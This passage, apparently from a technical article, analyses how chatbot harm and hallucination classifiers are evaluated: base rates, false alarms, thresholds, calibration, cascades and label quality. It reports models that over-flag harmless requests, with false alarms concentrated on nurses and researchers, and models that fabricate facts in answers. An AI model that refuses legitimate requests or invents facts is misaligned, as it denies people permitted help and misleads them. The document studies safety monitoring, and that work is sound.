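The harm classifier raises about twenty false alarms for every harmful conversation it catches, while most of the hallucination classifier's flags are correct. So an AUC of 0.95 could be enough for a warning label on doubtful answers and far too low for automatic bans. The harm classifier looks better in the last row because an unflagged conversation is almost certainly harmless, but that was already true before the check. An unflagged answer still has a 1 in 19 chance of containing a hallucination, so users cannot assume that an answer without a warning is right.

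A false-positive rate near 1% is realistic for a good classifier. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) presents HERALD, a classifier that follows a prompt's representation through the layers of a language model. Its average false-positive rate on seven sets of harmless prompts was between 1.1% and 1.4%, depending on the underlying model. The rate varied widely between sets, from zero on code and school mathematics to between 3% and 6% on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. An operator whose users mostly send general instructions might see a rate of 5%, which would reduce precision in the harm example to 1%.

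Precision on a benchmark can be very misleading if most of the examples are positives. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports a precision of 99.4% for a small classifier and concludes that almost nothing it blocks is harmless. The test set had 5,761 harmful texts and only 600 harmless ones. If 1 text in 1,000 were harmful, the same recall (70.8%) and false-positive rate (3.8%) would give a precision of 1.8%.

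Precision also varies widely among classifiers on real traffic. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, cites an earlier test on messages from real Polish users. Precision was 77.7% for Bielik Guard, 31.6% for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 11.4% for a small version of Qwen3Guard. Bielik Guard flagged 2.83% of the messages, so given its precision, at least 2.2% of all messages were harmful. The test sets in *Baszta* are 43.7% and 100% harmful, and classifiers that flag a lot do well on them. *Baszta* therefore warns that rankings do not transfer between such test sets and real traffic. Part of the gap in precision may come from differences in policy rather than weaker classification, because Qwen3Guard has categories that the Polish policy lacks, and flags under those categories count as errors.

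### How common harm and hallucination are

The best public estimates of prevalence come from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card. OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and used a language model to label the results. From these labels, the company forecast that about 8.6 in 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy, about 70 its policy on sexual content and about 20 its policy on mental health. These rates cover answers before any classifier blocks them.

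Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release with the same graders, though one was too low by a factor of 21. When positives are rare, precision is nearly proportional to prevalence, so a fivefold error in the forecast causes a nearly fivefold error in expected precision.

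For hallucination, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8% of responses from GPT-5 in its thinking mode, 11.6% from the main GPT-5 model, 20.6% from GPT-4o and 22.0% from o3. OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2 used a similar method, in which a model with web access checks answers to prompts representative of real use. According to the news site Aigazine, that card's chart shows 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. The 7.3% is about one and a half times the 4.8% in the earlier chart, apparently for the same model, so the measured rate also depends on the choice of sample, grader or settings.

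Newer models probably make fewer errors, but OpenAI no longer publishes a comparable rate in its main system cards. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's factuality on conversations that users had flagged for errors, and warns against treating the results as production rates.

The definition of hallucination can affect the measured rate more than the choice of model does. Williams and colleagues also tracked "fabricated facts", a type of misaligned behaviour that graders identified with access to the model's reasoning. In GPT-5.2's production traffic, its rate was 268 per 100,000 answers, or 0.27%, far below the rates for major factual errors. The next table applies the classifier from the first example (50% recall, 1% false-positive rate) to several of these estimates.

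| Positive case | Estimated prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Major incorrect claim, GPT-4o | 20.6% | 93% |
| Major incorrect claim, GPT-5 thinking | 4.8% | 72% |
| Fabricated facts, GPT-5.2 | 0.27% | 12% |
| Disallowed sexual content, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.07% | 3% |
| Harassment, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0086% | 0.4% |

One in 10 is therefore a reasonable round estimate for factual errors in 2025 models, and 1 in 1,000 is a high estimate for harmful answers in any one of these categories. Harmful requests are more common than harmful answers, at a few percent of requests judging by the Polish test and ToxicChat. A classifier of requests can so have much higher precision than a classifier of answers with the same ROC curve.

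The smallest estimates are the least certain, because the graders that produce them are classifiers and make false positives too. If a grader wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 harmless answers as harassment, it would report 10 cases per 100,000 answers even if there were none, and that is more than the forecast rate. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

Limited sample sizes also make the prevalence of the gravest harms hard to measure directly. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that a behaviour must occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million.

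### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson (1999) applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, crediting the idea to earlier work by Matthews. The paper begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

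Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions. Each intrusion affects about ten records, so counting every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a system that detects every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering recall from 100% to 70% only reduces that share to 58%. But raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize attacks.

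The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares this requirement with published test results. Detectors of unusual behaviour had false-positive rates several orders of magnitude too high, while the best detectors of known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement. Axelsson doubted that the good results would hold in real use, partly because the harmless background traffic in one major test hardly varied between training and testing.

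The argument also depends on how people react to alarms. Axelsson believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore a system that was usually wrong, even with enough time to investigate every alarm. There were no experiments on intrusion detection, so the evidence came from studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that people lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. For a chatbot, this concern applies to flags sent to human reviewers. Automatic blocking avoids the problem, but its false alarms affect users directly.

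Flags can be useful even when precision is low. In the harm example, a flagged conversation is still almost fifty times as likely to be harmful as an average one. The later paper *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring all of them makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies to avoid both extremes.

### False alarms in long conversations

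Axelsson counted ten records as one event and admitted that this avoided a hard question: how much data a detector should examine before deciding. The same question applies to chat classifiers. A developer may report a false-positive rate per message, but a user cares whether a flag interrupts the conversation.

Suppose a classifier checks a conversation 200 times, perhaps once for each message or tool result in a long coding session, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per check. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

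1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Even a very low false-alarm rate per check would interrupt almost one in five harmless long conversations. Keeping the false-alarm rate for the whole conversation at 0.1% would require a rate of about 1 in 200,000 per check.

However, the checks aren't independent, because messages in a conversation usually share a topic and a user, and a classifier that takes the whole conversation so far as input processes much of the same text at every check. If a nurse's first question about drug doses causes a false alarm, the next ten probably will too. In the extreme case where all 200 checks in a conversation give the same result, only 0.1% of harmless conversations get a flag.

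In a more plausible case between these two, 5% of harmless conversations are about sensitive subjects, and each check wrongly flags 2% of these and none of the rest. The average false-positive rate per check is still 0.1%. About 4.9% of all harmless conversations get a flag, far fewer than 18%, but they include 98% of those about sensitive subjects. Correlation reduces the number of people affected and concentrates the false alarms on nurses, security researchers and others with legitimate reasons to discuss dangerous things.

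Repeated checks also improve recall. If a harmful conversation contains five harmful messages and the classifier has a 50% chance of catching each one, it will catch at least one 97% of the time, again assuming independence. To avoid assuming independence, the operator can take the highest score from each of many complete conversations and choose a threshold based on those maximums. The sample has to include conversations as long as those in production.

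### Choosing a threshold

Many operators start with a false-positive budget, which may come from what users will tolerate or from staffing. If reviewers can read 1,000 flagged conversations out of a million, the threshold can flag at most 0.1% of the traffic. To hold the false-positive rate at 0.1%, an operator can score 10,000 harmless conversations and set the threshold so that only ten exceed it. At that rate and an AUC of 0.95, recall is about 22%, and precision is 18% if 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful. Compared with a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier raises 999 false alarms per million conversations instead of 9,990, but it misses 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones instead of 500.

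When false alarms are limited, recall is sensitive to the highest-scoring harmless texts. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes an experiment with a guard model trained on harmful requests and on safe requests containing a word that suggests harm, but on no ordinary harmless text. The guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts a score close to 1. The threshold had to rise to 0.9995 to keep false alarms within the limit, and recall fell to 40%, or 18% on outside test data. Adding ordinary harmless prompts to the training data fixed most of the problem.

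An operator who is more worried about misses than false alarms can instead set a recall target, choosing the threshold that catches, for example, 95% of known positives. At an AUC of 0.95, the equal-spread formula then gives a false-positive rate of about 25%. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a million conversations would produce 950 correct flags and about 248,000 false ones. Setting a recall target also requires a representative sample of positives, which is hard to get when they are rare and attackers change their methods.

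Expected cost puts both errors on one scale. Let λ be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. The average cost per text, in units of one false alarm, is

cost = (1 − π)F + πλ(1 − R)

The next table gives the total for a million conversations, 1 in 1,000 of them harmful, at three thresholds of a classifier with an AUC of 0.95.

| False-positive rate | Recall | Cost if λ = 10 | Cost if λ = 100 | Cost if λ = 1,000 |
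|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 52,450 | 74,950 | 299,950 |
| 1% | 50% | 14,990 | 59,990 | 509,990 |
| 0.1% | 22% | 8,799 | 78,999 | 780,999 |
| No classifier | 0% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, only the strictest threshold is better than having no classifier. At a hundred times, the middle threshold is best, and at a thousand times, the loosest is. Choosing this ratio, λ, is hard because the harm from a missed weapons recipe is very uncertain and the two errors affect different people. But a budget or a recall target also implies a value of λ, even if nobody writes it down. Kramár and colleagues made their choice explicit by weighting the different errors of their Gemini probes.

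### When the score is a probability

If a score is a calibrated probability p, the cost rule is to flag the text when p exceeds 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 100, the threshold is about 1%. Language models that judge harm do not produce calibrated probabilities without adjustment.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Each model either flagged an item or left it alone. Hu recorded the probability the model gave to its choice and the confidence it stated on a scale from 1 to 10. On average, the models were 94% confident and 74% accurate. The stated ratings were better calibrated than the probabilities for every model, but were also too high.

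The models also erred in opposite directions. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Some of this difference reflects each model's threshold for flagging an item rather than what it can recognize, and that threshold can be arbitrary. On a benchmark of moral judgements, OLMo missed 80% of the immoral actions and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. After Hu swapped the letters of the two answer options, OLMo missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%.

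Overconfidence is easy to reduce. Hu divided the logarithm of each model's odds by a single number, the model's temperature, fitted on half of the items. This cut the calibration error on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, without changing any decision or the order of the scores. Mistral-7B's temperature, for example, was 5.7, which turns a confidence of 99.9% into 77%.

A probability calibrated on a balanced benchmark is wrong where harm is rare. If half the texts in a test set are harmful, a score of 90% means the odds that a text is harmful are 9 to 1. If only 1 text in 1,000 is harmful in production, and the harmful and harmless texts are otherwise similar to those in the test set, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of 0.9%. An operator has to correct the probability for the prevalence of harm before using the cost rule.

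Hu used the same cost formula to find the best model for various prevalences and cost ratios. When 1% of items were harmful, OLMo had the lowest cost of the six models, even if a miss cost ten times as much as a false alarm. At that ratio, OLMo's cost was 0.15 per item, while flagging nothing would cost 0.10. OLMo therefore ranked first mainly because it flagged the fewest items, and none of the six models was worth using at that threshold.

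Hu also tested whether a model's low confidence identifies the items that a person should check. Sending the least confident half to a reviewer reduced the average error rate on the remaining items from 26% to 15%. The rate fell from 14% to 4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo, which was often confidently wrong. Having people read half of a million conversations is impractical, so review in production would have to cover a much smaller share or use a cheaper reviewer, such as another model.

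### Two stages

A cascade of a cheap classifier and a more expensive one can raise precision at little cost in recall. Suppose the first stage passes on 95% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones, and the second flags 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. With a million conversations, 1 in 1,000 of them harmful, the numbers are:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
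|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Passed on by the first stage | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Flagged by the second stage | 855 | 999 | 46% |

The full system has a recall of 85.5%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a precision of 46%. The second classifier alone would catch 900 harmful conversations but raise 19,980 false alarms, for a precision of 4.3%. The first stage improves precision by making harmful conversations almost twenty times as common in the traffic that reaches the second stage. It also means that the expensive second classifier has to read only about 5% of all traffic.

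The calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors, both among harmful conversations and among harmless ones. A harmless conversation that the first stage wrongly flags must then be no more likely than any other harmless one to be wrongly flagged by the second. That is doubtful, because the harmless conversations passed on are disproportionately hard negatives, such as defensive security questions, and two classifiers trained on similar data may both mistake them for attacks. If the second stage wrongly flags 20% of the harmless conversations it receives instead of 2%, there are 9,990 false alarms and precision falls to 8%. In the worst case, the first stage passes on all 19,980 harmless conversations that the second classifier would flag on its own, and precision falls to 4.1%, slightly below what the second classifier achieves alone.

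Stages that use different information, such as a probe and an LLM judge, may share fewer errors. The operator can check this by measuring the second stage's false-positive rate on harmless conversations that the first stage flagged, rather than on a random sample of harmless traffic.

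## How hallucination and harm labels are made

A benchmark compares a classifier's scores with labels that a person or a program assigned, so an AUC of 0.95 shows only that the scores agree well with those labels. The error rates in the previous section assumed that every label was correct. Hallucination labels usually come from comparing the model's answer with a reference answer, using a word-matching formula or an LLM judge. Harm has no reference answer, so someone has to decide whether a text breaks a written policy.

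Studies of labelling often report Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures how far two labellers agree beyond what luck would produce. If they agree on a share p of the items and would agree on a share q by chance, then

κ = (p − q)/(1 − q)

On a balanced test set q is 0.5, so 90% agreement gives a κ of 0.8.

### Word overlap with a reference answer

The easiest way to label an answer is to count the words it shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a formula designed to grade summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of that sequence by the length of the answer gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. The score is the F1 of the two. Researchers choose a cutoff, often 0.3 or 0.5, and label every answer below it a hallucination.

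*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this failure. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813". The texts share one word, so recall is 1, precision is 1/12 and the score is 2/13, or 0.15. ROUGE therefore labels a correct answer as a hallucination. An answer of n words that contains a one-word reference scores 2/(n + 1), so a cutoff of 0.3 rejects every correct answer longer than five words. ROUGE can also accept a wrong answer. If the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes", half the words match and the score is 0.5, which is above the cutoff.

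Papers differ on whether that wrong answer counts as correct. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules that earlier studies used. One study required a score above 0.3, another above 0.5, and a third at least 0.5, so the last two would label "23 episodes" differently. Valjakka and colleagues also searched for the cutoff that best matched human labels on their own data and got values between 0.03 and 0.07, far below all three. Even with those cutoffs, agreement with the human labels was only κ = 0.40 to 0.48.

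### The same detectors under two sets of labels

Janiak and colleagues measured how much ROUGE labels distort the results of hallucination detectors. They took 3,610 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD, and collected answers from two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They labelled each answer twice, once by ROUGE-L with a cutoff of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the reference and labelled it "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse", and the researchers counted refusals as hallucinations.

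They tested six detectors. Perplexity and length-normalized entropy measure how uncertain the model was about its words. Semantic entropy is the sampling method described earlier, here with ten answers. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet are statistics of the model's internal activations. The table gives AUCs on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open for these six and for a detector that measures only answer length.

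| Detector | AUC, ROUGE labels | AUC, judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Perplexity's AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, the largest fall among the six detectors. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that percentage is relative to the lower number. Relative to the original 0.852, the drop is 31%. Guessing scores 0.5, so perplexity lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing. Semantic entropy rose from fifth place to first in the ranking.

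Answer length predicted ROUGE labels better than any of the six detectors did. Mistral tended to give long answers while the references were short, and ROUGE accepted only 7.8% of its answers, compared with 39.0% for the judge. The judge therefore accepted at least a third of the answers that ROUGE rejected. Janiak and colleagues found that ROUGE's most common error was to penalize correct answers for their length. They also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing the content, and four repetitions raised the measured AUC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

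For Mistral, the correlation between ROUGE-based and judge-based AUCs across methods and datasets was 0.55, so a ROUGE-based result only weakly predicts a judge-based one. Llama's results changed less. Averaged over the three datasets, the AUC for semantic entropy rose from 0.751 with ROUGE to 0.760 with the judge, though Eigenscore's fell from 0.763 to 0.686. The gap between ROUGE-based and judge-based AUCs also tended to shrink when the prompt contained sample questions with short answers, since the models' answers then looked more like the references.

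Answer length did well even under the judge's labels. With sample answers in the prompt, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had a mean AUC of 0.713, and only semantic entropy, at 0.732, was better. Some of this is a real signal, since wrong answers tended to be longer and accuracy fell from 70% to 60% when the prompt asked for a detailed answer instead of a brief one. But the result weakens the case for the complex methods. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may mostly measure length, using much more computation than a direct count.

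The evidence for trusting the judge over ROUGE comes from a human study. Three annotators checked 200 of Mistral's answers on NQ-Open and agreed well with one another (κ = 0.80). ROUGE and the judge each caught 95.7% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong, but 73.6% of the judge's hallucination labels were right, compared with 40.1% of ROUGE's. Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these numbers probably exaggerate both the error rates and the gap. The study still shows that the judge is usually right when the two methods disagree.

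### What an LLM judge is asked

Other comparisons also favour LLM judges, with reservations. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, examined six types of hallucination metric on four datasets and 37 language models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. On the two datasets with human labels, GPT-4 as a judge had the highest average agreement, at 0.74, where guessing would get roughly 0.5. An ensemble of GPT-4 and four other metrics got 0.72. The gap means little, because Kulkarni and colleagues measured the judge by F1 and the ensemble by precision-recall area.

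The other metrics were erratic. A classifier trained on dialogue scored 0.83 on one set of conversations and 0.49 on another. Two metrics were right about 80% or more of the answers in a pair of datasets, but only because they labelled every answer a hallucination and most of the answers were. Metrics also gave conflicting trends as the 37 models got larger, so the choice of metric could change a conclusion about whether bigger models hallucinate less.

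An LLM judge's labels depend heavily on its instructions. Valjakka and colleagues collected three small models' answers to 300 questions, and a person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. A second person labelled 300 of them, and κ between the two was 0.81. Seven LLM judges then labelled the answers using different prompts. Under a faithfulness prompt, any claim the reference did not support counted as a hallucination. Under a factual correctness prompt, only claims that were false or contradicted the reference counted. The answer about *Pride and Prejudice* names Jane Austen, while the reference mentions only a year, so the name is a hallucination under the first prompt but harmless extra detail under the second.

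With the faithfulness prompt, κ between GPT-5.4 and the human labels was 0.31, 0.24 and 0.02 for the three models' answers. For the third model, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of 147 correct answers. With the factual-correctness prompt, κ rose to 0.62–0.78. Claude Opus 4.7's κ changed much less, from 0.69–0.74 to 0.71–0.76, apparently because it applied the faithfulness prompt more loosely. Rewriting the faithfulness prompt to be as structured as the factual-correctness prompt brought no detectable improvement, so the difference came from the definition, not the level of detail. The best judge for most of the answers was still less reliable than a second person.

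The reverse mismatch occurs when researchers want to measure faithfulness but the judge's own knowledge affects its labels. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, inserted facts into accurate news summaries. One summary gained the detail that Belfast is "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but not in the article. LLM judges had to sort summaries into those with no hallucination, those with a true addition and those with a false one. GPT-4o's average F1 was 0.46, against 0.32 for random guessing, and true additions were the main difficulty. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the judges' own knowledge interfering with their assessment of what the article supports. The law firm that wants faithful summaries of its contracts would therefore need to check that a benchmark's judge can assess summaries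 against the source text alone.

### Human annotators and web searches

Researchers usually check automatic labels against human judgments, but annotators need good instructions and evidence. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, two annotators had verified answers and supporting evidence, and their agreement (κ) was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models. Part of that agreement comes from a precise rule that a wrong answer given with hesitation, or with "I don't know", counted as an error and not as a hallucination. Janiak and colleagues counted a refusal as a hallucination, and Li and colleagues dropped abstentions from OpenHalDet. A detector that flags uncertain answers would therefore get credit for flagging a refusal only under Janiak and colleagues' labels.

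Human labels can also change when people review them. In an experiment described in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people reconsidered summaries after reading an LLM's reasons for its verdict, and the share they considered hallucinated changed. It's hard to tell how much of that change was correction and how much was persuasion, but the paper reasonably warns against treating a single round of annotation as definitive.

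Reference answers are little use for long texts, which may contain dozens of claims that no reference covers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used web searches to check the names, dates and other specifics in long answers, then marked the fabricated tokens. These labels mostly cover entities, so an answer with real names but a faulty argument would count as free of hallucination. An AUC on them therefore measures how well a detector finds invented entities, such as court cases and phone models.

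### Random label errors

The effect of label errors on the AUC is easy to calculate if they are random. Suppose a fraction a of the labelled positives are really negative, and a fraction b of the labelled negatives are really positive. Suppose also that, among texts with the same true status, the errors have nothing to do with the classifier's score. Let A be the true AUC. Drawing one labelled positive and one labelled negative then gives four cases:

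| Labels in the pair | Chance | Chance that the "positive" scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Only the positive label is wrong | a(1 − b) | ½ |
| Only the negative label is wrong | (1 − a)b | ½ |
| Both wrong | ab | 1 − A |

In the middle two rows, both texts have the same true status, so neither is more likely to score higher. In the last row the labels are the wrong way round. Multiplying across and adding up gives

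observed AUC = (1 − a − b)A + (a + b)/2

If 10% of each group is mislabelled, an AUC of 0.95 becomes 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.1, or 0.86, and a perfect classifier gets only 0.90. Differences between classifiers also shrink by a factor of 0.8, so a gap of 0.05 becomes 0.04 and is harder to detect on a small test set. But the order of the classifiers stays the same as long as the mislabelled fractions of the two groups add up to less than 1.

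*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a paper on hallucination detection, supplies realistic values for a and b by comparing GPT-5 mini's labels with human labels for 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA. GPT-5 mini labeled 952 answers incorrect, but people labeled 83 of those correct, so a is 8.7%. People labeled 4 of the other 901 incorrect, so b is 0.4%. If the errors were random, a true AUC of 0.95 would appear as 0.91.

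Label errors lower the measured AUC more when positives are rare, because wrongly marked negatives then make up a larger share of the labelled positives, which raises a. Take a labeller that catches 90% of positives and wrongly marks 1% of negatives. On a balanced test set, a is about 1% and b about 9%, and a classifier with a true AUC of 0.95 scores 0.90. If only 1% of the texts are positive, over half of the labelled positives are wrong, and the same classifier scores 0.71. A good classifier could therefore look mediocre when tested on a natural sample of traffic.

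### Errors that favour a detector

Random labelling errors can only pull an AUC toward 0.5, but errors related to the detector's score can raise it. For example, suppose half of 100 answers are hallucinated, and long and short answers are equally common among the hallucinated and the correct. A detector that gives every long answer a high score and every short one a low score has a true AUC of 0.5. If the labeller catches every hallucination but also marks the 25 long correct answers as hallucinations, the labelled positives are 50 long answers and 25 short ones, and the labelled negatives are 25 short answers. The detector then scores the positive higher in two-thirds of the positive-negative pairs and ties the rest, which gives an AUC of 0.83. If the labeller had instead mislabelled 25 correct answers at random, the AUC would have stayed at 0.5.

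*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) proves the general result by splitting the observed AUC into the same four cases as the table above. With independent labelling errors, the quantities that reduce the AUC depend only on the labelling method, so they affect every detector alike and leave the expected ranking of detectors unchanged. If something about the answer affects both the detector's score and the labelling error, the chance that the detector ranks a pair as labelled changes in all four cases, including the two where it would otherwise be ½. The size of this change depends on the detector, so one detector can overtake another without being any better at finding hallucinations.

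They then conclude that a shared bias in the detector's favour raises the observed AUC above the true one. Strictly, their argument shows only that the bias raises it above the value that random errors of the same size would produce. The observed AUC exceeds the true one only if the bias raises it by more than the errors pull it toward 0.5. That is clearly the case in the length example, and the conclusion about rankings holds either way.

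Santilli and colleagues evaluated 8 detection methods with 7 labelling methods on 4 question-answering datasets and 4 models. The ranking of the detectors changed with the labelling method. One detector uses the probability that the model assigned to its whole answer. This probability shrinks with every added token, so the detector rates long answers as more doubtful. The rank correlation between its scores and answer length was about 0.9 in absolute value. ROUGE-L scores, which measure word overlap, also correlated with length, at between −0.5 and −0.7. When answer length alone was used as a detector, it was competitive with real detectors under labels based on word overlap or similarity, but came last under labels from LLM judges, which had almost no correlation with length.

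Four people also rated each of 450 answers, which allows a direct comparison of the labelling methods.

| Labelling method | κ with human raters |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, cutoff 0.5 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L, cutoff 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L, cutoff 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L recall (all reference words present) | 0.71–0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as a judge | 0.80–0.85 |
| AlignScore (a model trained to check consistency) | 0.82–0.87 |
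| Another human rater | 0.83–0.86 |

On this evidence, the two model-based methods are almost as good as a person at judging whether an answer matches a reference. The raters were told to compare each answer with the reference, ignore their own knowledge, and accept extra detail unless it introduced a contradiction. The table therefore doesn't show that the methods catch false details that the reference never mentions, a kind of error that the human labels of Valjakka and colleagues include.

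Janiak, Kulkarni, Santilli and their colleagues all prefer LLM judges, mostly because the alternatives are worse. But a judge can share a bias with a detector. Santilli and colleagues warn about using the same language model for both, since an error it makes as a judge may recur when it acts as the detector. Similarly, a probe trained on a judge's verdicts may learn the judge's biases along with the signs of hallucination. It would then score well on any test set labelled by that judge. Testing the probe on a few hundred human labels would reveal this problem.

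Researchers can also make a favoured method look better, even unintentionally, through their choice of labels. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately chose the labelling method to improve one detector's ranking, and counted how often each detector could reach the top three. A result is more convincing if it holds under several labelling methods than if it depends on a single cutoff.

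### Harm labels on borderline cases

Annotators who see only a prompt can't always tell what the user intends. A novelist who asks a chatbot how a character could poison a dinner guest without making the doctor suspicious might want a plausible paragraph or a usable method. A security student who asks for a program that records keystrokes for a class assignment may or may not be telling the truth. A policy that forbids help with violence or cyberattacks doesn't settle these cases, because the disagreement is about what the person is trying to do.

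For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues selected prompts to which an ensemble classifier gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. The prompts came from WildGuardMix, a large labelled collection. Annotators wrote down what the user seemed to want, without assuming motives that the text did not support, and rated each prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. A prompt asking how to become the apprentice of a master poison-maker in a role-playing game was labelled "uncertain safe". A request for a comedy sketch about refugees, supposedly for a study of humour, was labelled "uncertain harmful". A request for an insult about a hairy back was labelled "completely harmful", which would surprise many operators.

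After the researchers reduced the scale to safe or harmful, κ between annotators was 0.55. Relabeling moved 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe, so 27.5% changed in total. There is some evidence that the new labels are better. A classifier trained on them had an average F1 of 0.811 on two outside datasets, compared with 0.800 for one trained on the original labels, but the outside datasets also have debatable labels.

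The formula for random errors gives a rough idea of what such disagreement does to an AUC. On a balanced test set, suppose each annotator independently mislabels a fraction e of both classes. Then κ = (1 − 2e)², and the highest AUC that a perfect classifier could get is

1 − e = (1 + √κ)/2

That limit is 0.87 for a κ of 0.55, and 0.95 for the κ of 0.81 that Valjakka and colleagues found for factual correctness. An AUC of 0.93 on borderline harm labels from a single annotator would be above the 0.87 limit, perhaps because the classifier had learned that annotator's habits. The calculation assumes that every prompt has a right answer, which annotators sometimes miss. The novelist's question may have no right answer until an operator decides how much risk to accept.

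Disagreement is smaller on clearer cases. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, reports a κ between GPT-4o and human annotators of 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in strictness. To check their labels, Mishra and colleagues had two people label the same pairs of prompt and answer. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. The LLM judge marked 163, and it agreed with the first annotator better than the two people agreed with each other. Validating a judge against one person may therefore mainly show that the two have similar standards.

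Labels from different language models also conflict. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares models' labels for BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers, and finds that each pair of models conflicted on 10% to 20% of the samples. Earlier studies found more disagreement among people than among models on such tasks, so the paper estimates that relabelling the dataset with different human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels.

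Different written policies add to the disagreement. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests the safety of models that answer from retrieved documents, had three automated judges label the same answers. κ was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, which follow different policies, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two pairs. Each judge was more sensitive to certain types of harm. These κ values reflect both differences in policy and mistakes in applying it, and separating the two would require the same people to label the same texts under each policy. The judges showed broadly similar trends when averaged over many samples, which supports using them to compare the overall safety of language models, but an AUC depends on the label of each text.

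A guard model trained on a policy that differs from the operator's will tend to flag content that the operator allows but the training policy forbids. For the operator, these flags are a systematic bias rather than random noise. A benchmark labelled under the training policy shares that bias and will count the flags as correct.

### Leaving out the uncertain cases

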